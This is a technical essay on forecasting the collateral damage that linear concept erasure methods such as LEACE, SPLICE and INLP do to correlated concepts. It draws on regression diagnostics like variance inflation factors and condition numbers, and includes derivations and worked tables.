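# Predicting the Side Effects of Concept Erasure with Multicollinearity Diagnostics

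## Concept erasure, its side effects and the diagnostics borrowed from regression

Concept erasure techniques remove a chosen concept from a neural network's internal activations. The concept might be a person's gender, which a tool for screening job applications should ignore, or a word's part of speech, which a researcher removes to see how much the network depended on it. These techniques are good at removing their target, but they often damage other concepts too, mainly those correlated with the target in the data. The people who apply them generally learn which concepts were damaged by testing the network afterwards.

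Regression analysis has a similar, older problem. It predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of predictors, and when some predictors carry much the same information (multicollinearity), their individual weights cannot be estimated reliably from the data. Since the 1970s statisticians have measured this overlap with standard diagnostics such as the variance inflation factor and the condition number. If overlap between concepts causes the side effects of erasure, the same diagnostics might predict them before anyone modifies the network.

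### Representations, directions and projection

A neural network processes its input in a series of layers, each of which represents the input as a long list of numbers. This list, the vector x, is called the input's representation at that layer, though papers about text usually call it an embedding. Erasure is often tested on Bias in Bios, a set of short biographies labeled with each person's gender and profession, which De-Arteaga and colleagues published in 2019. BERT, an early language model from Google, turns each biography into one vector (768 numbers in the model's base version), and a simple classifier then predicts the person's profession from that vector. The vector also contains information about the person's gender, which someone might erase so that the predictions don't depend on it.

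Each biography's representation is a point in a 768-dimensional space. The vector from the average point for women to the average point for men is a concept direction for gender. Another comes from a probe, a small predictor, usually linear, trained separately to predict a concept from the representation. A linear probe computes w·x + b, a weighted sum of the 768 numbers plus a constant, and the sign of the result gives the predicted gender. The weights w also form a direction in the space. The two directions can differ because the difference of averages is how representations change with gender, while the weights are chosen to best detect gender amid everything else that varies.

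Projecting a concept out flattens the space along the concept's direction. If v is that direction, scaled to length one, an orthogonal projection replaces each vector x with x − (v·x)v. For example, if gender lies along v = (1, 0) in two dimensions, biographies at (3, 4) and (−2, 4) both move to (0, 4) and no longer differ on the gender axis. But if "nurse" lies along (0.6, 0.8), partly aligned with gender, the same projection shortens it to (0, 0.8). *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) gives the general rule that a fraction 1 − ρ² of the squared length remains, where ρ is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. An oblique projection flattens the space at a slant instead, and the slant can be chosen to leave a second direction unchanged.

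### How the erasure methods work

Most methods aim at linear guardedness, which means that no linear predictor of the target concept does better than a constant guess. Nora Belrose and colleagues proved in *LEACE* (2023) that this is equivalent to an easily checked condition, that the average representation is the same for every value of the concept, so every number in x has zero covariance with the concept. Equal averages are sufficient because, under any convex loss, a linear predictor does at least as badly on the individual biographies as it would if each were replaced by the average of its group. If the two groups have the same average, the predictor would give both the same output, so it can't beat a constant guess.

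Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel and colleagues proposed in 2020, trains a linear probe for the concept, projects the representations onto the directions that the probe ignores, and repeats with a new probe until no probe succeeds. When Belrose and colleagues used it to remove part-of-speech tags from BERT, 20 rounds deleted 360 dimensions, but a classifier could still predict the tags more accurately than by always guessing the most common one. According to *Iterative Erasure Counts Depend on the Choice of Coordinates* (2026), earlier comparisons found that once a targeted projection has achieved guardedness, further INLP steps can resemble random projections, so later rounds may have little to do with the target concept.

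LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) needs one step and deleted 17 dimensions in the same test. It subtracts the mean from x and whitens the result, which means rescaling the space so that all directions have unit variance and are uncorrelated. It projects the whitened vector onto the subspace correlated with the concept, reverses the whitening, and subtracts the result from x. In symbols, r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ), where μ is the mean, W the whitening matrix, W⁺ its pseudoinverse and P the orthogonal projection onto the correlated subspace. Among all affine maps that achieve linear guardedness, LEACE changes the representations least on average. For a two-valued label, such as gender in the biographies, it removes one dimension.

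LEACE does not depend on what the representations will be used for. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduces SPLICE, which adds the condition that the covariance between the representations and one named concept to be kept, such as profession, stay exactly the same. An older method, spectral attribute removal (SAL), deletes the same subspace as LEACE and SPLICE, but uses an orthogonal projection without whitening.

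### What an erasure costs

Belrose and colleagues tried LEACE on the biographies. A profession classifier was right 79.3% of the time on the original vectors and 77.3% on the erased ones. The gap between women and men in how often the classifier recognised their true profession, taken as a root mean square over professions, fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they refitted the classifier on the erased vectors, its accuracy was 78.1% and the gap rose again to 0.158.

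The two-point drop in accuracy is an average over all the professions, so it can hide a large loss in one of them. The figures also depend on the readout, meaning the predictor downstream of the erasure. A frozen readout keeps the weights it learned on the original vectors, whereas a refitted one can learn to use whatever profession information is left. *LEACE* does not make clear how the classifier behind the 77.3% was fitted, so comparing that figure with 78.1% gives only a rough idea of how much the readout matters. In theory it can matter a lot. Holsteg and colleagues proved that after refitting without regularisation, all projections that delete the same subspace lead to identical predictions, so the choice between LEACE, SAL and SPLICE matters only if the readout is frozen or regularised.

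Erasing a concept does more damage to information that is more strongly correlated with it. Holsteg and colleagues built versions of the biography data in which being a professor and being male coincided more and more often, erased gender, refitted a regularised classifier and tested it on data where the two were unrelated. As the correlation in the training data rose, LEACE and SAL removed more of the covariance between representation and profession, and their accuracy fell further behind that of SPLICE. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a method that also guards against nonlinear predictors. The researchers made one kept variable increasingly dependent on the erased concept and left others independent. The independent variables stayed almost perfectly recoverable, while the dependent one degraded smoothly as its dependence rose. This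 is encouraging for forecasting damage, although the researchers had set the overlap themselves.

Side effects depend on the erasure method as well as on the overlap between concepts. When Belrose and colleagues deleted part-of-speech information from every layer of Meta's language model LLaMA 7B, its prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL. Deleting random subspaces of the same size left the loss at 0.69. Both methods targeted the same concept, so a forecast based only on the concepts would be wrong about at least one of these results.

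### Unlearning and steering

Erasure in this sense changes a network's activations but not its weights, whereas unlearning changes the weights. To make a language model lose its knowledge of dangerous virology, for example, an engineer trains it further on a forget set of texts about that subject, so that it does badly on them, and on a retain set, so that it keeps its other abilities. Success is defined by the model's behavior after this training, not by linear guardedness. The distinction between erasure and unlearning is not perfectly sharp, since some researchers have applied projections to the weights.

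Steering adds a multiple of a concept direction v to x, giving x + αv, where the user picks the strength α to push the model's output towards the concept or away from it. Unlike after erasure, a probe can usually still read the concept, because every point has moved by the same amount. Some interventions fall between steering and erasure. Directional ablation sets the component of x along a direction to zero, as an orthogonal projection does. *Value Entanglement* (2026) found that this did not reliably disrupt a language model's moral ratings, and subtracted the component twice, which flips its sign and keeps its size. *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (2026) distinguishes erasure, which makes a variable unrecoverable, from targeted editing of a representation. A diagnostic that predicts the side effects of adding a direction would therefore still need to be tested on deleting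 one.

### Variance inflation and tolerance

Suppose that an economist regresses house prices on floor area and number of rooms. Large houses have more rooms, so the data contain few cases that would show what an extra room is worth at a fixed floor area, and the estimated weight on rooms could change a good deal with a new sample. O'Brien (2007), in *A Caution Regarding Rules of Thumb for Variance Inflation Factors*, writes the sampling variance of the weight on predictor i as

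σ² / [(1 − Rᵢ²) · Σxᵢ²]

where σ² is the variance of whatever the regression leaves unexplained, Σxᵢ² is the sum of the predictor's squared deviations from its mean, and Rᵢ² is the share of the predictor's variance that the other predictors explain linearly. The tolerance is 1 − Rᵢ², the share that the others leave unexplained. The variance inflation factor, or VIF, is its reciprocal, 1/(1 − Rᵢ²). A VIF of 10 means that the variance of the weight is ten times what it would be if the predictor were unrelated to the rest, and its standard error about 3.2 times.

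Because Rᵢ² comes from a regression on all the other predictors together, the VIF can detect overlap that pairwise correlations miss. *Regression with Highly Correlated Predictors* gives the example of blood measurements that are exactly collinear even though their pairwise correlations are all below 1. Something similar happens with any set of percentages that add up to 100.

When features are strongly correlated, a regression's weights can no longer be interpreted reliably. *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression* (Sharma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines data on 21,263 superconducting materials with 81 features, many of them near-duplicates such as the mean and the weighted mean of the same atomic property. With features like these, the fitted weights can change sharply from one sample to the next and take opposite signs on physically similar features, even when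 the predictions generalise well. A linear probe on a network's activations is the same kind of regression, with hundreds of correlated inputs.

### Condition numbers and variance decomposition

The condition number came to statistics from numerical analysis. Any table of data has singular values, which measure how far the data extend along each of a set of perpendicular axes. The condition number is the largest singular value divided by the smallest. It is 1 for a cloud of points shaped like a ball and very large for one shaped like a sheet of paper. Belsley and Klema explained to economists why this ratio matters in a December 1974 working paper, *Detecting and Assessing the Problems Caused by Multicollinearity*. When a linear system is solved, an error in the data can grow by a factor as large as the condition number, so with a condition number of 10,000, an error in the tenth decimal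 place of the data can affect the sixth decimal place of the solution.

A table with many columns can contain several near-dependencies at once. Condition indexes separate them. Each singular value has its own index, which is the largest singular value divided by that one. Variance-decomposition proportions show which predictors each near-dependency harms. They split the sampling variance of every weight into parts, one per singular value, and the part for a small singular value is large when the predictor takes part in that near-dependency. SAS, the maker of a widely used statistics package, tells its users that they have a collinearity problem when one high condition index accounts for more than about half the variance of two or more weights. *Multicollinearity*, a later working paper by Belsley, tested the procedure on tables in which known near-dependencies grew step by step from weak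 to almost perfect.

A VIF is computed for one predictor, and a condition number for the whole table of predictors. For two predictors with mean zero and equal variance, both depend only on the correlation r between the predictors. The VIF is then 1/(1 − r²), and the condition number is the square root of (1 + r)/(1 − r).

| Correlation r | Tolerance | VIF | Condition number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 0.75 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
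| 0.800 | 0.36 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 0.894 | 0.20 | 5 | 4.2 |
| 0.949 | 0.10 | 10 | 6.2 |
| 0.980 | 0.039 | 25.5 | 10 |
| 0.998 | 0.0044 | 225.5 | 30 |

### The customary cut-offs and their critics

Textbooks usually treat a VIF of 5 or 10 as a sign of trouble. O'Brien traces the 10 to Marquardt in 1970 and several later authors, and the 5 to Menard, who in 1995 called a tolerance below 0.20 a cause for concern and one below 0.10 almost certainly serious. The standard source for condition indexes is a 1980 book by Belsley, Kuh and Welsch. SAS reports that they proposed values of 30 to 100 as a sign of moderate to strong collinearity. SAS's *The REG Procedure* also gives their lower threshold of about 10, where weak dependencies may start to affect the estimates. As the table shows, the VIF thresholds are much stricter, since a pair of predictors needs a VIF of about 225 before its condition number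 reaches 30.

O'Brien objects that the VIF is only one of several factors that determine how precise a weight is, so a high VIF may be harmless. He compares a regression with a VIF of 1.25, 100 cases and 40% of the outcome's variance explained with another that has a VIF of 20, 397 cases and 90% explained. The second estimate is more precise, with a t-statistic of 3.67 against 3.00. Kalnins and Praitis Hill (2023) argue in *The VIF Score. What is it Good For?* that a low VIF is no reassurance either, because leaving a relevant variable out of a regression can bias the weights on correlated predictors and also lowers their VIFs. In *Additional caution regarding rules of thumb for variance inflation factors* (2024), they confirm O'Brien's result, but only for regressions with no specification error. The problem of omitted variables also matters for erasure. A table of concepts contains only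 those that somebody thought to label, so the diagnostics cannot flag an unlabelled concept or take account of its correlations with labelled ones.

Condition numbers depend on units. Liao and Valliant (2012), in *Condition Indexes and Variance Decompositions for Diagnosing Collinearity in Linear Model Analysis*, note that shrinking one column of the table can make the condition number arbitrarily large, and that Belsley therefore advised scaling every column to the same length first. The field has been divided since the 1980s over whether to subtract the column means as well. Marquardt argued that centring removes a spurious source of ill-conditioning, while Belsley argued that it masks real dependencies involving the constant term.

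### Suppressor variables

The idea of a suppressor variable comes from separate work on predicting outcomes from psychological tests. In 1941 Paul Horst noticed that a variable uncorrelated with the outcome can still improve a prediction. As *Suppression situations in psychological research* (1991) recounts, he named such variables suppressors because they cancel the part of another predictor's variance that is unrelated to the outcome, much as a second microphone that picks up only a room's hum can help to clean the recording from the first. Friedman and Wall (2005), in *Graphical Views of Suppression and Multicollinearity in Multiple Linear Regression*, treat suppression and multicollinearity together. Because of suppression, simple correlations can fail to predict the side effects of erasure. A readout for profession may use a direction that is uncorrelated with profession, and deleting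 that direction would then harm the readout.

### The forecasting question

A test of side-effect prediction uses a fixed network, layer, erasure method, target concept z and list of kept concepts, with readouts that are either frozen or refitted. Each kept concept gets a score computed only from the representations before erasure. After erasure, the drop in performance of each kept concept's readout is measured. The test is whether the scores rank the kept concepts in the same order as these drops, and whether a collinearity diagnostic predicts that order better than a simpler score, such as the plain correlation between each kept concept and the target.

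Regression diagnostics do not directly answer that question. The VIF of gender in a table of concepts is a single number, so it cannot rank the professions. Each profession has its own VIF, but the VIF of "nurse" measures its overlap with every other concept in the table, including those that are not being erased, such as "physician". Computing the VIF from "nurse" and gender alone excludes those other concepts, but with only two concepts the VIF increases with the squared correlation and therefore gives the same ranking as the squared correlation. The VIF can therefore add something only where several concepts overlap jointly.

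VIFs and condition numbers also serve a different purpose. They measure how unstable an estimated weight is, and more data removes much of that instability. Ten times as many biographies would make a probe's weights more stable, but a nurse direction close to the gender direction would stay there. The Rᵢ² in the VIF, which measures shared variance, might carry over to erasure, but there is no reason to expect the cut-offs of 5, 10 or 30 to apply.

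Searches repeated in December 2026 found no study that ranks kept concepts by VIF before an erasure and then checks the ranking against the measured losses. This is weak evidence that none exists, because such a calculation could easily sit unnoticed in an appendix. *ICON decomposition* (2026) estimates how much of the variance of a layer's activations each of many concepts accounts for, which is a different quantity from the loss after an erasure. The nearest work is *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026), on sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that break a representation into many separate features. It considers an edit along the direction u from which a probe reads a concept, and writes the variance inflation of that direction as (uᵀΣu)(uᵀΣ⁻¹u), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the features. The product is at least 1. It equals 1 only if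 the probe's score is uncorrelated with every direction at right angles to u, and in that case changing the features along u matches the way they naturally vary with the score. A higher value means the two differ. The paper treats the quantity as a proxy for dependence among the features' scores, and cautions that it does not bound the error from omitted variables within a subgroup of the data.

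## What the algebra predicts when a correlated concept is projected out

If a linear readout predicts the kept concept from a single layer, regression algebra can be used to calculate the loss from an erasure in advance, using only covariances of the original representations. The share of the kept concept's linear signal that survives is a tolerance, so its reciprocal is a VIF, though it differs from the VIF computed from a standard table of concepts. The erasure formulas and the theorem about refitted readouts are published results. Results below without a named source are derived here from the published ones.

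### The LEACE problem and its solution

Suppose the representations x have mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, and z is the target concept, for example gender, coded as 1 for women and 0 for men. The vector c = Cov(x, z) lists the covariance of each coordinate of x with gender, and it points along the difference between the two groups' averages. A linear eraser replaces x with Px for some matrix P, which changes the covariance with gender to Pc. *LEACE* proves that the erased representation linearly guards gender exactly when Pc = 0.

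Many matrices meet this condition, including the zero matrix, which deletes everything. LEACE is the one that moves the representations least, in average squared distance:

minimise E‖Px − x‖² subject to Cov(Px, z) = 0

The general solution whitens, projects and unwhitens. For a single target concept it has a simpler form. Let ẑ = cᵀΣ⁻¹x be the best linear prediction of z from x, which is what an ordinary least-squares regression outputs. Then LEACE is

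x′ = x − c · ẑ / Var(ẑ)

The covariance of x with ẑ is again c, so the subtracted term is the prediction from regressing each coordinate of x on ẑ. LEACE therefore replaces each coordinate with its residual from that regression.

No smaller edit would remove all of the covariance with z. To do that, an eraser must subtract from coordinate i an amount that has the same covariance with z as the coordinate itself, cᵢ. The subtracted amount is a linear function of x, and the regression error z − ẑ is uncorrelated with x, so the subtracted amount must also have covariance cᵢ with ẑ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its variance is then at least cᵢ²/Var(ẑ), and it reaches that minimum only if it is a multiple of ẑ. The same reasoning applies to any weighted sum of coordinates, so a single map is optimal for every weighting of the dimensions.

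LEACE is usually an oblique projection. Earlier researchers used orthogonal projections because they take each point to the nearest point of a given subspace. But *LEACE* points out that guardedness determines only what the projection deletes and leaves open which subspace the points land on. An oblique projection onto a better subspace can move the points less.

### The SPLICE problem and its solution

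SPLICE has the same objective and one more constraint. If y is the concept to be kept, such as being a professor, the problem is

minimise E‖Px − x‖² subject to Cov(Px, z) = 0 and Cov(Px, y) = Cov(x, y)

Holstege and colleagues solve it for any number of target and kept concepts. In whitened space their projection deletes the target's direction and leaves two things unchanged, the kept concept's direction and everything at right angles to both. (The version that Holstege and colleagues published at the NeurIPS conference calls the method SPLINCE.)

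With one concept of each kind, the solution again comes down to a regression. Let ŷ be the best linear prediction of y from x, and r the correlation between ŷ and ẑ. The part that SPLICE subtracts must now be uncorrelated with ŷ, so ẑ itself will no longer do. Its place is taken by t, the residual of ẑ after a regression on ŷ:

x′ = x − c · t / Var(t)

When r is zero, t equals ẑ and SPLICE is the same as LEACE. When r is 1 or −1, t is zero and the problem has no solution. In between, Var(t) = (1 − r²)Var(ẑ), so SPLICE moves the representations 1/(1 − r²) times as far as LEACE in mean squared distance. This factor, which is 2.78 at r = 0.8, is the VIF of two predictors with correlation r.

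### Refitted readouts and the tolerance formula

Suppose we erase gender and then train a new readout for professors. A readout with weights a, applied to Px, outputs aᵀPx, which is the same as applying the weights Pᵀa to the original x. As a ranges over all weight vectors, Pᵀa ranges over exactly the vectors orthogonal to the subspace that P deletes. Two erasers that delete the same subspace therefore allow the same set of predictions, and a fit without a penalty on the weights will find the same best one. This is why unregularised readouts make identical predictions after LEACE, SAL and SPLICE, as Holstege and colleagues prove.

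It also tells us what the best prediction is. The available readouts are those whose output is uncorrelated with z, and hence with ẑ. Among these, the closest to y is ŷ minus its regression on ẑ. The variance of that residual is (1 − r²)Var(ŷ), so

R²(after) = R²(before) · (1 − r²)

where R² is the share of y's variance that a linear readout explains. In absolute terms, R² falls by the squared correlation between y and ẑ. The factor 1 − r² is the tolerance of ŷ in a table of two predictors, ŷ and ẑ. Note that r is the correlation between the two predictions, which can differ a lot from the correlation between the two labels.

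For example, suppose a readout explains 60% of the variance in the professor label, and its output correlates at 0.8 with the best linear prediction of gender. The VIF is 1/(1 − 0.64) = 2.78. Projecting out gender leaves 36% of the linear signal, so R² falls from 0.60 to 0.216.

| Correlation r of ŷ and ẑ | VIF | Linear signal lost | An R² of 0.60 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.316 | 1.11 | 10% | 0.54 |
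| 0.500 | 1.33 | 25% | 0.45 |
| 0.707 | 2 | 50% | 0.30 |
| 0.800 | 2.78 | 64% | 0.216 |
| 0.894 | 5 | 80% | 0.12 |
| 0.949 | 10 | 90% | 0.06 |

The usual VIF cut-offs are far too lax for this purpose. Some textbooks use a VIF of 5 as the threshold for concern, but at that level four fifths of the signal is already lost. Keeping the loss to a tenth or less requires a VIF below about 1.11. A larger sample can compensate for a high VIF in a regression, but adding more biographies can't restore a signal that has been erased.

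A loss of R² looks smaller when expressed as accuracy. If half the people are professors and the readout's scores are normally distributed with equal variance in both groups, an R² of 0.60 corresponds to an accuracy of 89%, and 0.216 to 70%. The 10% loss of R² in the first row of the table lowers accuracy only from 89% to 86%. If concepts start out equally readable, forecasts based on tolerance and measurements of accuracy should therefore agree on which concepts lose the most, but not on the percentages.

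### Erasing several concepts at once

Erasing several target concepts deletes one direction for each, and the refitted readout must be uncorrelated with all the predictions ẑ₁, …, ẑₖ. The surviving share becomes 1 − R²(ŷ | ẑ₁, …, ẑₖ), where R² is the share of ŷ's variance that the erased predictions jointly explain. This is the tolerance of ŷ in a table that contains one kept concept and all the erased ones. The table excludes the other kept concepts because they are not being erased. The formula also covers a target with more than two values, such as part of speech, if each value is treated as a separate target.

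Only here does the VIF differ from a squared correlation. Suppose that ŷ has a correlation of 0.5 with each of two erased predictions. Erasing either one alone costs a quarter of the signal. The cost of erasing both depends on how the two are related:

| Correlation between ẑ₁ and ẑ₂ | Signal lost when both are erased | VIF of ŷ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 28% | 1.4 |
| 0 | 50% | 2 |
| −0.5 | 100% | infinite |

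In the last row, ŷ is exactly the sum of the two erased predictions, so erasing both removes it completely. Its correlation with each of them is only 0.5, which on its own would suggest a moderate loss. Adding the two separate losses gives 50% in every row, which is right only when the erased concepts are uncorrelated.

### Three different correlations

A forecaster could measure the overlap between two concepts in at least three ways, which can give completely different results: by the angle between their directions in the original space, by the correlation between their labels, or by the r in the tolerance formula.

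Write k = Cov(x, y) for the kept concept's direction, as c is the target's. The correlation between ŷ and ẑ is then

r = kᵀΣ⁻¹c / √(kᵀΣ⁻¹k · cᵀΣ⁻¹c)

which is the cosine of the angle between the two directions after whitening. Without Σ⁻¹ it would be ρ, the cosine of the raw angle. The two are equal when all directions of the representation have the same variance and no correlation, which is not something to count on in a trained network.

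Raw and whitened cosines can differ even in a representation with two uncorrelated coordinates. Suppose the first coordinate has a standard deviation of 3 and the second of 1. The concept directions (3, 1) and (3, −1) then have a raw cosine of 0.8. Whitening divides the first coordinate by 3, which gives the orthogonal directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), so the kept concept loses nothing when the other is projected out. If the original directions are instead (1, 1) and (1, −1), their raw cosine is 0, but whitening turns them into (⅓, 1) and (⅓, −1), whose cosine is −0.8. Refitting then recovers only 36% of the kept concept's signal. Ranking concepts by raw cosine would therefore get both cases wrong.

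This is consistent with the rule in *Hidden not Deleted* that an orthogonal projection leaves a fraction 1 − ρ² of a direction's squared length. That rule gives how far the concept still moves the representation. How well a readout can detect that movement also depends on how much other variation there is along the same direction, which Σ describes.

The correlation between labels can be even more misleading. A medical embedding might encode a disease and contain nothing about the patient's sex except what the disease implies. If men have the disease slightly more often, the average embedding for men differs slightly from the average for women, and the difference lies exactly along the disease direction, so c and k are parallel and r is 1 or −1. Erasing sex then deletes the entire linear signal for the disease, even if the labels have a correlation of only 0.05.

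The same conclusion follows from a proposition in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), which studies medical image embeddings that hospitals share for one authorised task. The paper considers a task label, such as a collapsed lung, that is statistically associated with a sensitive attribute, such as a chest tube. It proves that after a linear erasure of the attribute, no linear score whose averages depend only on the task label can distinguish the task's two classes. In the example with sex and disease, every linear score has averages that depend only on the task label, so none can distinguish the classes after the erasure.

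### A published forecast from label association

Their work also contains the published result most similar to the tolerance formula. He and colleagues forecast the loss in AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. They measure the association by β, the difference in how common the condition is between the two groups. If 75% of patients with a chest tube have a collapsed lung and 25% of the others do, β is 0.5.

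An informative score would normally have a higher average among the patients with tubes. Guardedness forbids this, so the score has to shift. If it separates sick from healthy patients by the same distance d in both groups, the shift must lower the scores of the tube group by βd relative to the other group. Sick patients with tubes then look more like healthy patients without them. With normally distributed scores, the AUROC for these pairs falls to

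Φ((1 − β)Δ/√2)

where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function and Δ is d divided by the scores' standard deviation within each group. For the opposite pairs, sick patients without tubes against healthy ones with tubes, 1 + β replaces 1 − β.

Suppose that the AUROC within each group is 0.90 and β is 0.5. The AUROC then drops to 0.74 for pairs that follow the association and rises to 0.97 for opposite pairs. If half of all patients have a collapsed lung and half have a tube, 56% of pairs follow the association and 6% are opposite, so the overall AUROC is about 0.81, compared with 0.90 if there had been no shift.

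This forecast uses only the association between the labels and the AUROC within the groups before erasure. On 85 pairs of attributes in face photographs, it explained 92 to 96% of the variation in the loss from pairs in different groups. That is good evidence that statistics gathered beforehand can predict the damage to a linear readout, though the tolerance formula uses different statistics. The forecast assumes that erasure leaves the separation within each group intact. In the medical example with sex and disease, it would predict a negligible loss because β is tiny, but erasure removes the whole linear signal. The tolerance formula doesn't require this assumption, but it predicts R² rather than AUROC.

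### The price of sparing the kept concept

An oblique projection can leave a kept direction untouched, but only by stretching something else. *Hidden not Deleted* proves how much. Let u and v be directions of length one with cosine ρ, and let P be any linear map that keeps the first and deletes the second, so Pu = u and Pv = 0. The norm of P, meaning the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector, is then at least

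1/√(1 − ρ²)

To prove the bound, we split u into a part along v and a part perpendicular to it, u = ρv + √(1 − ρ²)·s, where s also has length one. Applying P to both sides leaves u unchanged and removes the v term, so Ps = u/√(1 − ρ²). Since s has length one and Ps has length 1/√(1 − ρ²), the norm of P is at least 1/√(1 − ρ²).

This bound is the square root of a VIF, with ρ as the correlation. It is 1.67 at ρ = 0.8 and 3.2 at ρ = 0.95. When the directions coincide, no map can keep one and delete the other. *Hidden not Deleted* attains the bound with a map that discards everything except u. A projection that deletes v but leaves u and everything orthogonal to both unchanged has the same norm, so preserving those other directions doesn't require more stretching.

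The result is a special case of an older fact about projections. According to *On condition numbers of symmetric and nonsymmetric domain decomposition methods* (2019), the norm of an oblique projection is one divided by the sine of the smallest angle between the subspace it keeps and the subspace it deletes. In the context of signal processing, *Beyond Bandlimited Sampling* (2008) warns that an oblique projection can therefore greatly amplify noise, whereas an orthogonal one never lengthens a vector.

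Letting P preserve u and erase v approximately helps only a little. *Hidden not Deleted* shows that if P moves u by at most δ, leaves v with length at most ε, and has norm at most K, then δ + |ρ|ε ≥ 1 − K√(1 − ρ²). For ρ = 0.95 and K = 2, the right side is about 0.38, so if P deletes v completely, it must move u by at least about 38% of its length.

### Frozen readouts

When the readout is frozen, the choice of eraser matters. For a target with two values, every map that deletes only c has the form x′ = x − c·s, where s is a weighted sum of the coordinates that has covariance 1 with z. The erasers differ only in s. LEACE uses ẑ/Var(ẑ), SPLICE uses t/Var(t), and the orthogonal projection SAL uses cᵀx/‖c‖².

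If the frozen readout is the least-squares one, its output changes from ŷ to ŷ − Cov(ŷ, ẑ)·s. The squared error then grows by the variance of the subtracted term, and the result is

R²(frozen) = R²(before) · (1 − κr²), with κ = Var(s) · Var(ẑ)

κ is at least 1 by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. It is also the ratio of the mean squared distance the eraser moves the representations to the mean squared distance LEACE moves them. LEACE has κ = 1, so a frozen least-squares readout loses exactly as much after LEACE as a refitted one. Every other eraser of the same direction does at least as much damage as LEACE to every frozen least-squares readout.

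For SAL, κ equals (uᵀΣu)(uᵀΣ⁻¹u), where u is c scaled to unit length. Here, κ is exactly the factor by which an orthogonal projection multiplies the damage that LEACE would do. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* uses the same expression for directional variance inflation, with u as a probe's direction.

The table compares the methods on the worked example, where r = 0.8 and the original R² is 0.60. For SAL, κ depends on the data, and 1.5 is only an illustration.

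| Eraser | κ | R², frozen readout | R², refitted readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 1 | 0.216 | 0.216 |
| SAL | 1.5 | 0.024 | 0.216 |
| SPLICE, sparing y | 2.78 | −0.467 | 0.216 |

SPLICE has the worst result in the frozen column for the concept it is meant to protect. The negative value means that the frozen predictions have a larger squared error than a constant guess. SPLICE does keep the covariance between the readout's output and y at its original value, as designed. But it multiplies the output's variance by the VIF, because the output now also contains t, the part of the gender prediction unrelated to being a professor. In whitened space, this is the largest stretching that the norm bound requires, and it affects the kept concept's own readout.

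The poor score is less serious than it looks because SPLICE's frozen output is exactly the VIF times LEACE's, so both methods rank the biographies in the same order. A classifier that labels everyone above the average score a professor makes identical decisions after LEACE and SPLICE. Multiplying SPLICE's output by 0.36 brings R² back to 0.216. But SPLICE cannot recover the missing 64% of the signal, at least for a linear readout of this kind, because no weights on the erased representation can.

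SPLICE's advantage appears with regularised readouts, which are penalised for large weights. In whitened space, the smallest weight vector that gives the best available prediction is shorter after SPLICE than after LEACE by a factor of √VIF, or 1.67 in the example. The penalty therefore suppresses the kept concept less after SPLICE, and the difference grows with the correlation. This fits the experiment by Holstege and colleagues in which SPLICE pulled ahead as they increased the share of professors who were male.

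Protecting one concept can increase the loss for others. The frozen formula holds for every kept concept, protected or not, with the same κ. Suppose the predictions of "nurse" and gender have a correlation of 0.3. Under LEACE, the frozen readout for "nurse" loses 9% of its explained variance. If SPLICE protects "professor" at r = 0.8 but not "nurse", the loss is 2.78 times as large, or 25%.

When the target has two values, κ is the same for all kept concepts, so it does not affect their order by damage. LEACE and SAL may do very different amounts of damage, as they did to LLaMA's language modelling, but still harm the kept concepts in the same order, set by r². A forecast of the order can therefore be right for both methods even when a forecast of the size of the damage is right for only one. When an erasure deletes several directions, κ becomes a matrix and the order can differ between methods.

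### Where the assumptions can fail

The formulas describe linear readouts, and a nonlinear one may lose less. In chest X-rays, He and colleagues found that LEACE lowered the AUROC of a linear predictor of collapsed lungs by 0.176 and that of a small neural network by only 0.021. The network could still use information that the erasure had left in nonlinear form. Their forecast also greatly overestimated the losses of such networks. Methods that also guard against nonlinear predictors would remove this remaining information. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* explains why these methods must still damage a kept variable that overlaps with the target. If the variable carries much of the information about the target, keeping all of it would make the target recoverable, but a correlation no longer gives the size of the loss.

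The algebra also describes only a single layer. In a deep network, the readout for most capabilities is the whole stack of frozen, nonlinear later layers, which may depend on features that nobody has labelled. The effects of erasure at several layers are even harder to predict from the original covariances, because each edit changes the activations in later layers. When *LEACE* erases part of speech throughout a language model, it has to fit the erasers in sequence, each on activations that the earlier ones have already altered. The tolerance at layer 20 of the intact model may be a poor guide to the tolerance there after layers 1 to 19 have been edited.

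The prediction also assumes that the classifier is used on data from the same distribution as the data used for the erasure and the refit. Suppose r is 0.8 in the biographies used for those two steps, but gender and profession are unrelated in the population where the classifier is used. The refitted readout is still ŷ minus 0.8 times ẑ, with both scaled to unit variance. In the new population the second term is only noise, and after rescaling the readout keeps 1/(1 + 0.64), or 61%, of the signal instead of 36%. A forecast made on skewed data can therefore underestimate how much signal remains on balanced data. Fairness research often tests on balanced data, and the calculation would then need the covariances of both populations.

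Sampling error also matters because the covariances are estimated. An eraser fitted on one sample does not exactly guard the concept in another. He and colleagues calculate that, for a strong target signal, the squared length of the remaining difference between the group averages is proportional to d/n in whitened space, where d is the number of dimensions and n the number of examples. With 768 dimensions and a few thousand biographies, this isn't negligible. The remaining difference can also make actual losses smaller than predicted, as happened with the chest X-rays.

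The tolerance formula applies to an eraser that deletes c, the direction in which the group averages differ. INLP instead deletes the directions of a probe's weights. For a projection along some other direction v, vᵀΣ⁻¹x replaces the prediction ẑ in the formula, and the correlation with ŷ may be much higher or lower. Two people who erase "the gender direction" from the same layer can therefore delete different directions and cause different losses, even if both refit their readouts.

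## Suppressor effects and the choice of which direction to erase

Whether erasing a target concept preserves another concept can depend on which direction is erased, even when the two concepts are uncorrelated. The statistics of suppressor variables explain why.

### Suppressor variables

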